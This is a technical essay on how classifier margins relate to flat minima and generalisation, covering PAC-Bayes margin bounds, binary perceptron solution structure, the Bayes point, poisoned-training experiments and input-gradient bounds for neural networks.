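A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, where the weight vector w has a fixed length of one. (An extra input feature can replace the constant term b.) If the margin is g, then yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least g for every training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) and equals g for the example closest to the decision boundary.

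Moving w by δ changes the score of xᵢ by δ·xᵢ, which is at most ‖δ‖‖xᵢ‖ in size and reaches that maximum when δ is parallel to xᵢ, in either direction. The label of xᵢ therefore can't flip while ‖δ‖ is below g/‖xᵢ‖. If every input has length R, no label flips while ‖δ‖ is below g/R, and one particular move of length g/R brings the closest example's score to zero. So the largest ball around w in which no label flips has radius g/R, and the classifier with the widest margin has the largest such ball.

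Suppose the training set consists of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both labelled +1 and both of length one. The weight vector (0.8, 0.6) gives them scores of 0.96 and 0.28, so its margin is 0.28. Subtracting 0.28 times the second example from the weights moves them a distance of 0.28, to (0.576, 0.768), where that example scores zero. The unit weight vector with the largest margin lies halfway between the two examples, at about (0.99, 0.14), and gives both a score of 0.707. The weights can therefore move about two and a half times as far before a predicted label changes.

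We can also draw this in weight space, where every classifier is a point. Each training example defines a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to the example, and the weights that classify the example correctly lie on one side of it. The version space is the region on the correct side of every hyperplane. Here it is a quarter of the plane, from 37° below the horizontal axis to 53° above it. The vector (0.8, 0.6) points 37° above the axis, only 16° from the upper boundary, while the best direction is 45° from both boundaries.

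With more weights and more examples, the version space becomes a cone with many flat sides. Ruján's *Playing Billiard in Version Space* describes the maximum-margin classifier as the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside this cone. The sphere touches only the walls that belong to the closest training examples, called support vectors, which give the support vector machine its name.

If the training loss counts errors, it is zero throughout the version space, so all separating classifiers lie in the same flat basin. The Hessian is zero everywhere inside the basin, and the basin's volume is the same for all of them. The margin therefore corresponds to only one measure of flatness, the worst loss within a chosen radius. The wider a classifier's margin, the farther it lies from the basin's boundary.

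### From the margin to a guarantee

The safe ball leads to a bound on the test error through the PAC-Bayes argument. Herbrich and Graepel, in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, take as their prior the uniform distribution over all directions of w. Every classifier in the safe ball has a perfect training score. If the ball covers a fraction v of all directions, the complexity term for a classifier drawn at random from it is ln(1/v). Herbrich and Graepel show that this is at most about

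d ln(1 / (1 − √(1 − g²/R²)))

where d is the number of dimensions or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller.

A symmetry argument then extends the result from the random classifier to w itself. The ball is centred on w, so on any input at least half of the classifiers in it agree with w. Whenever w is wrong, at least half of the ball is wrong too, so the test error of w is at most twice the average over the ball. This avoids a limitation of the PAC-Bayes bounds for networks, which cover only the noisy network.

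With 5 features and a margin of 0.01R, the complexity term is about 50, which is low for such a narrow margin. With 1,000 features, at least as many examples as features, and a margin of 0.25R, it is about 3,450, because the share of directions that a ball covers shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. If there are more dimensions than examples, the bound is vacuous unless the margin exceeds about 0.9R.

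Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, removed the dependence on dimension by using Gaussian noise instead of a ball. Langford gives a particularly short version of the argument in a later tutorial. With noise of scale s around zero as the prior and around w as Q, the complexity term is 1/(2s²), because w has length one. The noise changes the score of an input by a random amount with standard deviation sR. At s = g/(3R), even the closest training example is three standard deviations from the boundary, so noise flips its label with a probability of only 0.13%. The complexity term is then

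9R²/(2g²)

whatever the number of dimensions. It contains the same ratio, R²/g², as the classical capacity bound, although the derivation doesn't use capacity at all. For linear classifiers, the simplicity argument and the margin argument are therefore one argument. A wide margin lets w tolerate more noise, and a w that tolerates more noise takes fewer bits to describe.

For a margin of 0.25R, the term is 72 regardless of the number of features. With 10,000 training examples and a 5% risk of failure, the bound guarantees a test error below about 1.3% for the noisy classifier and, by the same symmetry as before, below about 2.6% for w. Langford and Shawe-Taylor compare their constants of 9 or 18 with a constant of about 1,000 in an earlier margin bound. *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* later put their result into an explicit formula and showed that it is significantly tighter than bounds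 from older methods of proof. The bound from the ball is still sometimes tighter. With 5 features and a margin of 0.01R, the ball gives a term of 50, while the noise gives 45,000.

Linear classifiers also don't need the list of candidate noise scales that had to be drawn up in advance for networks. Shrinking the noise around w has the same effect on the labels as lengthening w with the noise unchanged. Langford therefore fixes the noise at scale one and varies the length of w in Q, and the bound holds for every length at once.

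At a margin of 0.25R, this noise has a scale of 0.083 per weight, so with 1,000 weights its total length is about 2.6. That is about ten times the radius of the safe ball and longer than w itself. The labels stay the same because only the part of the noise that lies along an example affects its score, and in 1,000 dimensions that part is small. The safe radius is set by the worst-case direction, and w can usually move much further in a random one.

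The argument also works with rounding in place of noise. Larsen and Schalburg describe a proof by Grønlund and colleagues that projects w at random onto k dimensions and then rounds each coordinate to a multiple of 1/√k. The number of possible results is exponential in k, so specifying one takes a number of bits proportional to k. If k is about R²/g² times a logarithmic factor, this procedure rarely changes a score by more than half the margin. The proof also covers classifiers that get some training examples wrong, or classify them correctly by a margin of less than g, but the bound then includes the fraction of such examples.

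### Networks with binary weights

With real-valued weights, the version space is a single connected region. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, it splits into separate pieces, and the classifier becomes a small model of a network with many separate minima. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) studies this model with N weights and with random inputs and labels. Each input is a list of N values, each +1 or −1, so all inputs and weight vectors have Euclidean length √N. The margin k is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/√N over the training examples.

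Flipping the sign of m weights changes w·x by at most 2m, and hence the score by at most 2m/√N. If a solution has margin k, no label can change while m is below k√N/2, so every weight vector within that radius is also a solution. With 10,000 weights and a margin of 0.4, any 19 weights can be flipped without changing a label. As with Gaussian noise, random changes do much less damage than the worst ones. Flipping 100 weights chosen at random typically shifts a score by about 0.2, whereas the worst choice of 100 shifts it by 2. There can therefore still be many solutions well beyond the guaranteed radius.

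Baldassi and colleagues calculated the local entropy to find out how plentiful solutions are near a given reference solution. The local entropy at a given distance is the logarithm of the number of solutions at that distance from the reference, divided by N, where distance is the fraction of weights that differ. It can measure flatness in a model without slopes or curvatures, and a high value means that the reference lies in a region dense with solutions. The table gives their results for one training example per two weights. The reference is a typical solution with the stated margin, and the count includes all solutions, whatever their margin.

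| Margin of the reference solution | Other solutions around it |
|---|---|
| 0 | None nearby |
| Between 0 and about 0.03 | A small dense ball, then a range of distances with no solutions |
| About 0.03 to 0.04 | Solutions at every distance, but fewer at intermediate distances than closer in |
| About 0.04 to 0.418, the maximum | A number that keeps rising up to large distances |

Solutions with a wide margin are exponentially rare, so a solution picked at random almost certainly has a margin close to zero. Reaching the nearest other solution from it requires flipping a fixed fraction of all the weights. Solutions with a wide margin lie closer together, and each is surrounded by exponentially many solutions with narrower margins. Two typical solutions with the same wide margin are still isolated from each other, but solutions with narrower margins fill the space between them. At short distances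 from a wide-margin solution, the number of solutions is nearly the same, on a logarithmic scale, as the number of all possible weight settings at that distance.

The dense regions shrink as training examples are added, and above 0.833 examples per weight there are no solutions. The large connected region breaks up earlier, at about 0.77, and researchers conjecture that no efficient training algorithm works beyond that point. Baldassi and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.73, by examining only the regions around maximum-margin solutions. They also ran an algorithm that searches for the densest regions on ten problems with 2,001 weights. The local entropy around its solutions was only slightly higher than around typical maximum-margin solutions, so in this model searching for a wide margin finds regions nearly as flat as searching for flatness directly.

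Random labels follow no rule, so this part of the work connects margins with flatness but can't test generalisation. For evidence on generalisation, Baldassi and colleagues rely on earlier studies of similar models whose labels followed a learnable rule. In those studies, solutions in dense regions generalised almost as well as possible. Baldassi and colleagues' own calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a general mathematical justification.

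Mathematicians have since confirmed parts of the picture. In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) studied a variant of the perceptron, a linear classifier of the kind discussed here, in which every score must lie between −k and k. A smaller k is therefore stricter. They showed that typical solutions for a small k are surrounded by exponentially many solutions for a larger k. Their proof applies when there are few examples per weight, and requires an assumption about how much the local entropy varies between training sets. *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025) cites a further result that, under minor technical assumptions, an exponentially large cluster of solutions with the greatest possible diameter exists when there are few enough examples per weight.

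The link between dense regions and successful training is less certain. In the symmetric model with c examples per weight, Barbier and colleagues found that, for small c, the number of solutions rises steadily with distance once k exceeds about 1.429√(c/ln(1/c)). The best algorithm proven to succeed needs k to be at least a constant times √c. This threshold is higher, and the ratio between the two grows as c shrinks. Either better algorithms exist, or dense regions can exist even when no efficient algorithm finds a solution.

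### Inputs of different lengths

The equivalence of margin and radius required all inputs to have the same length. In general, the margin is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ), while the safe radius is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖xᵢ‖, so the classifier that maximises one can differ from the classifier that maximises the other.

Stretching the first of the earlier two examples from (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8) leaves the walls in weight space where they were, because a wall depends only on the direction of its example. The largest ball therefore still has its centre at (0.99, 0.14) and a radius of 0.707, and the classifier at its centre still has a margin of 0.707. But the maximum-margin classifier moves to about (0.86, −0.52). The first example's score is now ten times larger for any given w, so w can turn towards the second example, which raises the margin to 0.995 but reduces the safe radius to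 0.0995, a seventh of what it was.

Herbrich and Graepel's bound depends on the safe radius, so they recommend scaling all inputs to the same length before training a support vector machine. They tested this on two small datasets, thyroid measurements and sonar recordings, with 100 random splits of each. They trained the machine on all products of up to p input features, which exaggerate differences in length. For inputs of lengths 1 and 2, the lengths of the expanded versions differ by a factor of 1.6 at p = 1 and 98 at p = 10. Scaling lowered the test error in almost all cases, and the improvement was statistically significant.

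This supports using the safe radius rather than the raw margin, though only on two datasets. The raw margin is still justified if the inputs are uncertain, because it is the distance an input can move before its predicted label changes. Scaling each input separately distorts that distance.

### The Bayes point

Even with inputs of equal length, the centre of the largest ball need not be the best point in the version space. Suppose every classifier in the version space is equally likely to be the true rule. The best prediction for a new input is then the majority vote among them. The new input adds another hyperplane in weight space, which may cut the version space in two. The majority vote is then the label given by the classifiers in the larger part. The Bayes point is the single classifier that comes closest to this vote on average. It is hard to compute exactly, but the centre of mass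 of the version space is usually a good approximation.

The two centres can be far apart if the version space is long and thin. In a triangle with a base of 1 and a length of 10, the largest circle that fits inside has a radius of 0.48 and touches the base. If a new wall runs parallel to the base just beyond the circle's centre, that centre is on the side with 9% of the area and disagrees with the other 91%. The centre of mass is a third of the way from the base to the tip, and any straight cut leaves at least 44% of the area on the centre of mass's side.

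*Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) uses a similar fact that holds in any number of dimensions. When a flat wall cuts a convex region in two, the side containing the centre of mass has at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. So if the centre of mass misclassifies an input, at least that fraction of the version space does too. Its test error is therefore at most e, or about 2.7, times the average error of a classifier chosen at random from the version space. This worst-case guarantee is weaker than the factor of 2 for the majority vote, but the centre of mass and the vote always agree when the version space is symmetric about its centre of mass.

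Ruján estimated the centre of mass by simulating a billiard ball that bounces around inside the version space and averaging its positions. He first compared the three candidate points on a polygon by measuring how unevenly lines through each point divided it. The average squared difference between the two areas was 1.44 for the Bayes point, 1.53 for the centre of mass and 7.36 for the centre of the largest inscribed circle.

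Ruján tested both methods on real data, using half of 208 sonar recordings of rocks and mines for training and the other half for testing. Both classified the training half perfectly. On the test half, the maximum-margin classifier scored 77.5% and the billiard 83.4%, a difference of only about six recordings. When Ruján swapped the two halves, the score fell to 73.3%. He reports consistent improvements of up to 5% on other real datasets, but only small ones on artificial random data, where he thinks the version space is rounder.

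A large-margin solution can also closely approximate the majority vote of functions that fit the training labels. Bernstein and colleagues studied kernel interpolation, which finds the smoothest function that passes exactly through the labels, where smoothness is defined by a kernel, a chosen measure of similarity between inputs. This function had almost exactly the same test error as the majority vote of random functions that fit the labels, drawn from a prior based on the same kernel.

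### Where the true rule lies

Physicists have calculated how much the choice of centre matters when a "student" perceptron learns the rule that a "teacher" perceptron uses to label random inputs. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives the error rates for very large perceptrons with many examples per weight. With c examples per weight, the test error is about 0.625/c for a random classifier from the version space, 0.5005/c for the maximum-margin classifier and 0.442/c for the Bayes-optimal classifier. At c = 10, these formulas give 6.3%, 5.0% and 4.4%. Maximising the margin thus achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement over a random choice.

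Buhot and colleagues also calculated how far the training examples lie from each classifier's boundary. With the maximum-margin classifier, no example is closer to the boundary than about 1.004/c. With the Bayes-optimal classifier, most examples are further away than this, but a few are arbitrarily close. The closest example determines the distance to the nearest wall, so the Bayes-optimal classifier lies near the edge of the version space. Buhot and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the version space may be far from spherical.

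The teacher lies even closer to the edge. This is less surprising, because random inputs can fall anywhere, and with enough of them some will land right next to the teacher's boundary. The true rule is therefore one of the sharper solutions, as measured by its safe radius. In this model, a wide margin helps because a classifier well inside the version space is a reasonable compromise between all the rules that might be true, but it doesn't indicate that the classifier is the true rule. Some training methods even outperform the maximum-margin classifier with solutions outside the version space, which get a few training examples wrong.

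The result is different if flatness is measured as an average over directions instead of the distance to the nearest wall. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020), in *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, studied linear classifiers for two overlapping clouds of points. In one case, with 0.7 training examples per weight, the lowest achievable test error was about 26%. They measured the local entropy around a classifier as the logarithm of the share of weight settings, at a given distance from it, that reached a chosen training error. This share grew as the classifier approached the Bayes-optimal one. The clouds overlap, whereas the teacher's problem is noiseless, but the two results are compatible because a classifier can be very close to a few walls and still have plenty of room in most directions.

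## The margin argument for neural networks, and its weak points

For a linear classifier, the margin determines exactly how far the weights can move before the prediction for a training example changes. This exact rule doesn't apply to a neural network, whose boundary is curved and depends on its parameters through several layers. Huang and colleagues argue that the connection still carries over. They say that ordinary training leads a network to flat minima, which has much the same effect as the explicit wide-margin rule of a support vector machine.

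### Moving the parameters moves the boundary

Small random changes to a network's parameters shift its decision boundary. If the boundary passes close to the training examples, some of them end up on the wrong side and the training loss rises quickly, which makes the minimum sharp. At a flat minimum, the same changes leave the network's predictions for nearly all the training examples unchanged, so Huang and colleagues infer that the boundary lies well away from the data. New examples that resemble the training examples should then also fall on the correct side.

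In a popular account of the same work in *Research Series*, Huang (2019) argues in the opposite direction, from wide margins to flat minima. With a wide margin, small shifts of the boundary misclassify few examples, so the minimum is flat. But Huang concludes the converse, that flat minima lead to wide margins.

Both directions of the argument depend on how far the boundary moves for a given change in the parameters. If small changes barely moved it, a network could be at a flat minimum with its boundary very close to the data. If small changes moved it far across the input space, even a network with a wide margin would be at a sharp minimum.

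### Networks trained to fail on new data

Ordinary training almost never finds a minimum that fits the training set and fails badly on new data, so Huang and colleagues made some. They "poisoned" the training loss with extra examples from the same source, on which they trained the network to be wrong:

L(θ) = (1 − β) × (average of −log p on the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) on the poison set)

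Here p is again the probability of the correct label, and β is the share of poison examples in each batch. The second term reverses the usual loss, so it is high when the network labels a poison example correctly. A large enough network can bring both averages close to zero.

Huang and colleagues first tried this on the swiss roll, a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral. They report that a six-layer network with ordinary training scored 100% on test points, while a poisoned network with the same architecture scored 7%. Both classified the training points perfectly. Guessing would score 50%, so the poisoned network had learned the rule and inverted it almost everywhere. Its training points sat right next to the boundary, on small "islands" of the correct class or at the tips of narrow "peninsulas". When Huang and colleagues plotted the training loss on a random plane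 through parameter space, the ordinary network lay in a wide basin and the poisoned one in a much narrower one.

Minima that generalise badly also lie close to the path of normal training. Huang and colleagues stopped an ordinary swiss-roll run after every tenth pass through the training data and switched to the poisoned loss. Each time they found a nearby minimum with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, whereas the uninterrupted run reached 98.5%.

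For a harder test, they used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, which includes 531,000 extra images that can serve as poison. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without poison from the same initial weights, and both networks reached 100% training accuracy. The ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test images, while the poisoned one scored 28.2% and was at a much sharper minimum. They also raised β gradually on the swiss roll. All the networks kept training accuracy above 99.5%, but as their test accuracy fell, their margins narrowed and their minima became sharper.

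These experiments are good evidence that a very narrow margin goes with a sharp minimum. They are weaker evidence that margins explain generalisation, because poisoning causes both narrow margins and poor generalisation. When a poison example lies near a training example of the same class, the network must give the two opposite labels, so the boundary has to pass between them. Fitting the wrong labels also lowers test accuracy. The experiments don't show that, among ordinary networks trained without poisoning, one that scores 94% has a wider margin than one that scores 92%.

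### The ring problem

If networks prefer wide margins, they should fail on problems where the correct boundary has a narrow one. Huang and colleagues built such a problem from red and blue points arranged in rings. With a wide gap between the innermost red and blue rings, the network consistently found the natural circular boundary. When the gap was narrowed so that the circle would have to pass extremely close to every point on both rings, two networks trained from different random starting points missed it. They drew boundaries that picked out red points individually and kept away from the more numerous blue points.

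This is a clever test because the margin argument predicts the failure. But a circle through a narrow gap also requires a function that changes very quickly across the gap, so a preference for slowly changing functions would cause the same failure. The problem also shows that a preference for wide margins helps only if the true classes are well separated.

### A change of input as a change of weights

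Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, supply the missing relation between parameters and boundary. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁, and everything after that depends on x only through the product W₁x. Moving the input therefore has the same effect as a suitable change to the weights. If x moves by δ, we can leave x where it is and add the matrix W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ instead, because

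(W₁ + W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²) x = W₁x + W₁δ = W₁(x + δ)

The length of the added matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖. This is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ stretches any vector.

Now suppose that no change to W₁ shorter than ρ flips a training label. If a point x + δ lies across the boundary from a training example x, the matching change of weights flips the label of x, so it must be at least ρ long. Every training example is therefore at a distance of at least

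ρ‖x‖ / ‖W₁‖

from the boundary. This holds at any depth and involves no approximation. For a linear classifier whose weights have length one, it is the exact relation between safe radius and margin. With inputs of length 10, ‖W₁‖ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the input margin is at least 0.5.

In a large network it is hard to find the shortest change that flips a label, so researchers usually measure curvature instead. Ma and Ying derive a version of the relation for the trace of the Hessian. Let f be the network's output, a single number, and let u be its gradient with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient of f in W₁ is uxᵀ, which has length ‖u‖‖x‖. The gradient in the input is W₁ᵀu, which has length at most ‖W₁‖‖u‖. Hence

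‖∂f/∂x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) ‖∂f/∂W₁‖

They then use the square loss, half the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Its Hessian has two terms for each example. One is the gradient of f multiplied by itself, and the other is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ times the second derivative of f. If the network interpolates, f(xᵢ) equals yᵢ and the second term vanishes. The trace T is then the average of ‖∂f/∂θ‖² over the training examples. Since W₁ is part of θ,

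average of ‖∂f/∂x‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² T / (smallest ‖xᵢ‖)²

A flat minimum therefore has small input gradients at the training examples, on average, provided that ‖W₁‖ is not too large.

The last step relates gradients to margins. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the boundary is where f = 0. If the network fits these labels exactly, its output must change by 1 between a training example and the boundary. If the slope stays roughly constant along the way, the distance between them is about 1/‖∂f/∂x‖.

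### A check on the simplest network

The function f(x) = a(w·x) is a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, so we can calculate everything exactly. Suppose two inputs, (1, √3) and (1, −√3), have label +1, and two others, (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3), have label −1. All four have length 2 and lie at a distance of 1 from the vertical axis. For any nonzero a, setting w = (1/a, 0) makes f equal to the first coordinate, which matches the label of every input.

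The input gradient has length a‖w‖ = 1, and the gradient in w has length 2a. The right-hand side of the inequality is then (1/a)/2 × 2a = 1, so the two sides are equal. The trace also includes the gradient in a, which is ±1/a, so T = 4a² + 1/a². The table shows the distance to the boundary that the trace guarantees for three values of a.

| a | ‖w‖ | Trace | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
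|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 400.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.04 | 0.02 | 1 |

The three networks compute the same function, but the margin bound gives the best guarantee for the sharpest one, because the bound depends on ‖W₁‖ as well as on flatness and the difference in ‖W₁‖ matters more here. The inequality also works in only one direction. Small gradients with respect to the parameters force small gradients with respect to the input, but large parameter gradients don't rule out a good margin, and the network with a trace of 400 has one. A sharp minimum therefore need not have a boundary close to the data, contrary to the second half of Huang and colleagues' argument.

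Ma and Ying reply that SGD doesn't find such lopsided solutions. In networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, a certain difference between the weight matrices of neighbouring layers hardly changes during training, and this stops one layer from growing alone. They measured ‖W₁‖ while training a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. It rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 steps, so its square grew nearly fivefold, but it then stayed at about 2.27 for the rest of the run.

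They also compared parameter gradients with input gradients in networks trained with different step sizes and batch sizes. The two were strongly correlated in the FashionMNIST networks and in VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Large steps and small batches gave low values of both.

The VGG-11 result is welcome because the derivation doesn't strictly cover convolutional networks. Ma and Ying include them because a convolution is also a matrix multiplication. But a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so its matrix entries can't change independently. For example, suppose a network applies a filter with a single weight k to two pixels and outputs kx₁ − kx₂. At the input (1, 0.9), the gradient in k is only 0.1, because the effects at the two pixels nearly cancel. The inequality would then limit the length of the input gradient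 to 0.074k, but its true length is 1.41k.

### An average over the training examples

The trace limits the average squared gradient, but the margin depends on the example closest to the boundary. Suppose 10,000 training examples have an average squared input gradient of 0.01. If their gradients are similar in size, each is about 0.1 and each example lies about 10 units from the boundary. But one example could account for the entire average, in which case its gradient would be 10 and it would lie only 0.1 units away.

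Ma and Ying partly close this gap. They show that SGD can stay near a minimum despite its noisy steps only if the averages of higher powers of the gradients are limited, as well as the average of the squares. Higher powers leave less room for exceptions, because given only the average of the 2k-th powers over n examples, one example can exceed the typical value by a factor of at most n^(1/(2k)). With 10,000 examples, this factor is 100 for squares (k = 1) and 2.5 for tenth powers (k = 5). However, a larger k requires a stronger form of stability, in which the k-th moments of SGD's fluctuations don't grow.

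The guarantees from stability alone are extremely weak at k = 1. For a million parameters, 50,000 training examples, a step size of 0.1, inputs of length 10 and ‖W₁‖ = 2.27, the bound on the largest input gradient is at least 320,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.000003. Real networks are much flatter than stability requires, since most of their Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero. The theorem explains why flatter minima might have smaller input gradients, but it doesn't establish a useful margin.

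### From training examples to new ones

All of this concerns the training examples. To reach new data, Ma and Ying assume that all but a small fraction ε of new examples lie within a distance δ of some training example. They also assume that the gradients don't grow too much in between, and that the true function changes slowly. The test error is then at most of the order of

n^(1/k) δ² + ε M²

where M is a limit on the size of the outputs.

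The assumption about distance is hard to satisfy. If the data lie on a surface with m dimensions, halving δ takes about 2ᵐ times as many examples, which is about a million times as many for m = 20. Wherever the assumption does hold with a small enough δ, copying the label of the nearest training example would also work, because the true function hardly changes over that distance. The argument therefore can't explain why networks do better than this rule.

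A related theory applies the assumption to the values that one of the network's layers computes (its features) rather than to the inputs. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), Petzka and colleagues connect generalisation with relative flatness, a measure that takes the size of the weights into account. *FAM* (2023) states two conditions for this connection. The training data must represent their source well, and small changes to the features must not change the correct label. These conditions are plausible for good features, but flatness doesn't ensure them.

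### Random directions and worst directions

Huang and colleagues describe the effects of random changes to the parameters and plot the loss on random planes. But a margin is the distance in the worst direction, which in high dimensions can be far smaller than the distance in a random direction.

Suppose an input with d coordinates lies at a distance g from a boundary that is locally flat. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the input closer to it. A random displacement of length r is spread evenly over all d directions, so its perpendicular part is typically about r/√d. The displacement must therefore be about g√d long to have a 16% chance of crossing the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and √3,072 is about 55. If the boundary is 0.25 away, random noise of length 4.6 flips the label only about once in 750 attempts, even though a change of length 0.25 straight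 towards the boundary is enough to flip it.

The same gap exists in parameter space. A random move of length r raises the loss by about ½r²T/d on average, where d is now the number of parameters. In a network with a million parameters and a trace of 100, a random move of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.00005. If the largest eigenvalue is 50, a move of the same length in the sharpest direction raises it by 25, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. A plot along random directions would make this minimum look almost flat.

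Ma and Ying's inequality avoids part of this problem, because the trace is a sum over all directions and bounds the full input gradient. The wiggling-boundary argument is still exposed to it, because if random changes to the parameters don't change how the training points are classified, this shows only that the boundary is far away in most directions. It may still be very close in a few.

However, test accuracy may depend on what happens in most directions from a training image, because new images come from the same source as the training images and nobody has chosen them to lie in the worst direction.

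### A margin in which space?

A support vector machine may first map its inputs to a list of features, such as products of pixel values, and then measure the margin in that feature space. The user chooses the map before training, so the labels do not influence the space. The capacity bound R²/g² relies on this, because R and g are distances in that space.

A neural network also ends with a linear classifier on features, but it learns the features from the labels. It can therefore create a wide margin in its last layer by stretching the directions that separate the training examples. If the earlier layers magnify a small difference between inputs a hundredfold, a margin of 1 between the features may correspond to a distance of only 0.01 between the inputs. A network that memorises random labels can in principle do this too, so a wide margin in learned features is weak evidence that a network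 has found a real pattern.

Distance between raw images isn't obviously a better choice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change thousands of colour values without changing what it shows, while a small change in the right place can turn an image of one digit into an image of another. Huang and colleagues end their paper with the open question of which margin metric applies to neural networks.

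### Adversarial examples

Small changes to an image often alter an accurate network's prediction, which shouldn't happen if the network owed its accuracy to wide input margins. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network misclassify it. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) used a standard attack on CIFAR-10 images that changes each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The attack moved images across the decision boundary and deep into the wrong class.

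An input margin measured in the worst direction therefore can't be what makes ordinary networks accurate. The objection is weaker if the relevant margin is measured in the directions in which natural images vary. But neither the theory of support vector machines nor Ma and Ying's inequality provides a guarantee for that margin.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that methods that make CIFAR-10 networks more robust also lead to flatter minima, and that methods designed to find flatter minima improve robustness. But the study measures the flatness of the loss on adversarial examples. That loss already depends on the input margin, because an image close to the boundary has a high adversarial loss. We therefore can't tell from this result whether flatness of the ordinary training loss widens the margin.

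### Flat because confident

The best evidence for the analogy concerns output margins. Lengyel and colleagues reported in *On flat minima, large margins and generalizability* (2021) that flatness and output margins are correlated in networks trained with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, prove a bound that helps to explain why. It applies to the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue is at most

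2C²(K − 1) × average of e⁻ᵐ

where m is the output margin of an example, K is the number of classes and C limits how quickly the scores change with the parameters. If C stays the same, large output margins therefore force the minimum to be flat.

The same effect makes Qiao and Wang's networks with random labels flat, so a flat minimum of this kind may reflect only confidence. An output margin leads to an input margin only if the scores change slowly with the input. If the output margin is m and its slope is at most s, the boundary is at least m/s away. With an output margin of 10 and a slope of up to 100, the boundary may be only 0.1 away, while an output margin of 2 and a slope of up to 4 guarantee a distance of at least 0.5.

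Morosini and colleagues found signs of such fragile margins with Muon, a training method that makes the parts of each update more equal in size. Networks trained with Muon had unusually large output margins on the training images but were badly overconfident on test images. Morosini and colleagues then tested the effect of smoothness directly by penalising the squared slope of the output margin with respect to the input. They trained a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with each of four methods, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters.

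| Training method | Test accuracy, ordinary loss | Test accuracy with slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| SAM | 85.0% | 84.1% |

The gains with SGD and AdamW support the idea that functions which change slowly around the training examples generalise better. The penalty did not help SAM, perhaps because seeking flat minima had already made the function smooth enough. The networks were small, the runs were short, and the accuracies were low for CIFAR-10, so the results in the table may reflect the early part of training more than the best achievable networks.

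Walter and colleagues separate confidence from the position of the boundary. They study relative sharpness, the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights w multiplied by ‖w‖². For one example under cross-entropy, they show that it equals

‖w‖² × ‖φ‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the list of features that enters the last layer and pⱼ is the probability given to class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.18 if the network is 90% confident and 0.002 if it is 99.9% confident. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so a confidently wrong answer gives the same low value as a confidently right one.

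Multiplying w by a constant above 1 raises the confidence without changing any predicted label or moving the decision boundary. With two classes and an output margin of 2, multiplying w by 5 raises the margin to 10 and reduces the relative sharpness by a factor of about 90, even though ‖w‖² grows by a factor of 25. Walter and colleagues scaled w in a trained ResNet-18 by constants from 0.25 to 50 and measured the loss along the same weak adversarial attacks. In the flatter versions, the loss stayed almost constant for longer and then rose sharply. Images with lower sharpness also had wider regions of constant loss around them. Flatness therefore gives some stability near an example, but these regions were too small to prevent labels from flipping.

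The theorem has the same limitation. The guaranteed radius grows as the sharpness falls, but only up to a ceiling that depends on how strongly the earlier layers magnify changes in the input, and flatness in the last layer can't remove that magnification.

In the stronger attack, with changes of up to 8/255, the sharpness of the loss on the attacked image rose to a peak near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept growing. The attacked image ended up in what Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley", a large flat region where the network is confidently wrong. They found the same pattern in three other architectures and on CIFAR-100. The attack doesn't change the parameters, and the sharpness is measured for the loss on one image, so this doesn't directly test whether flat minima of the training loss generalise better. But it does mean that flatness at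 a given input can't be used as a sign that the prediction there is correct.

### Compression instead of generalisation

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, keep Ma and Ying's derivation but conclude instead that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses its inputs, meaning how close together it maps inputs that differ slightly. Whether compression improves generalisation is a separate question.

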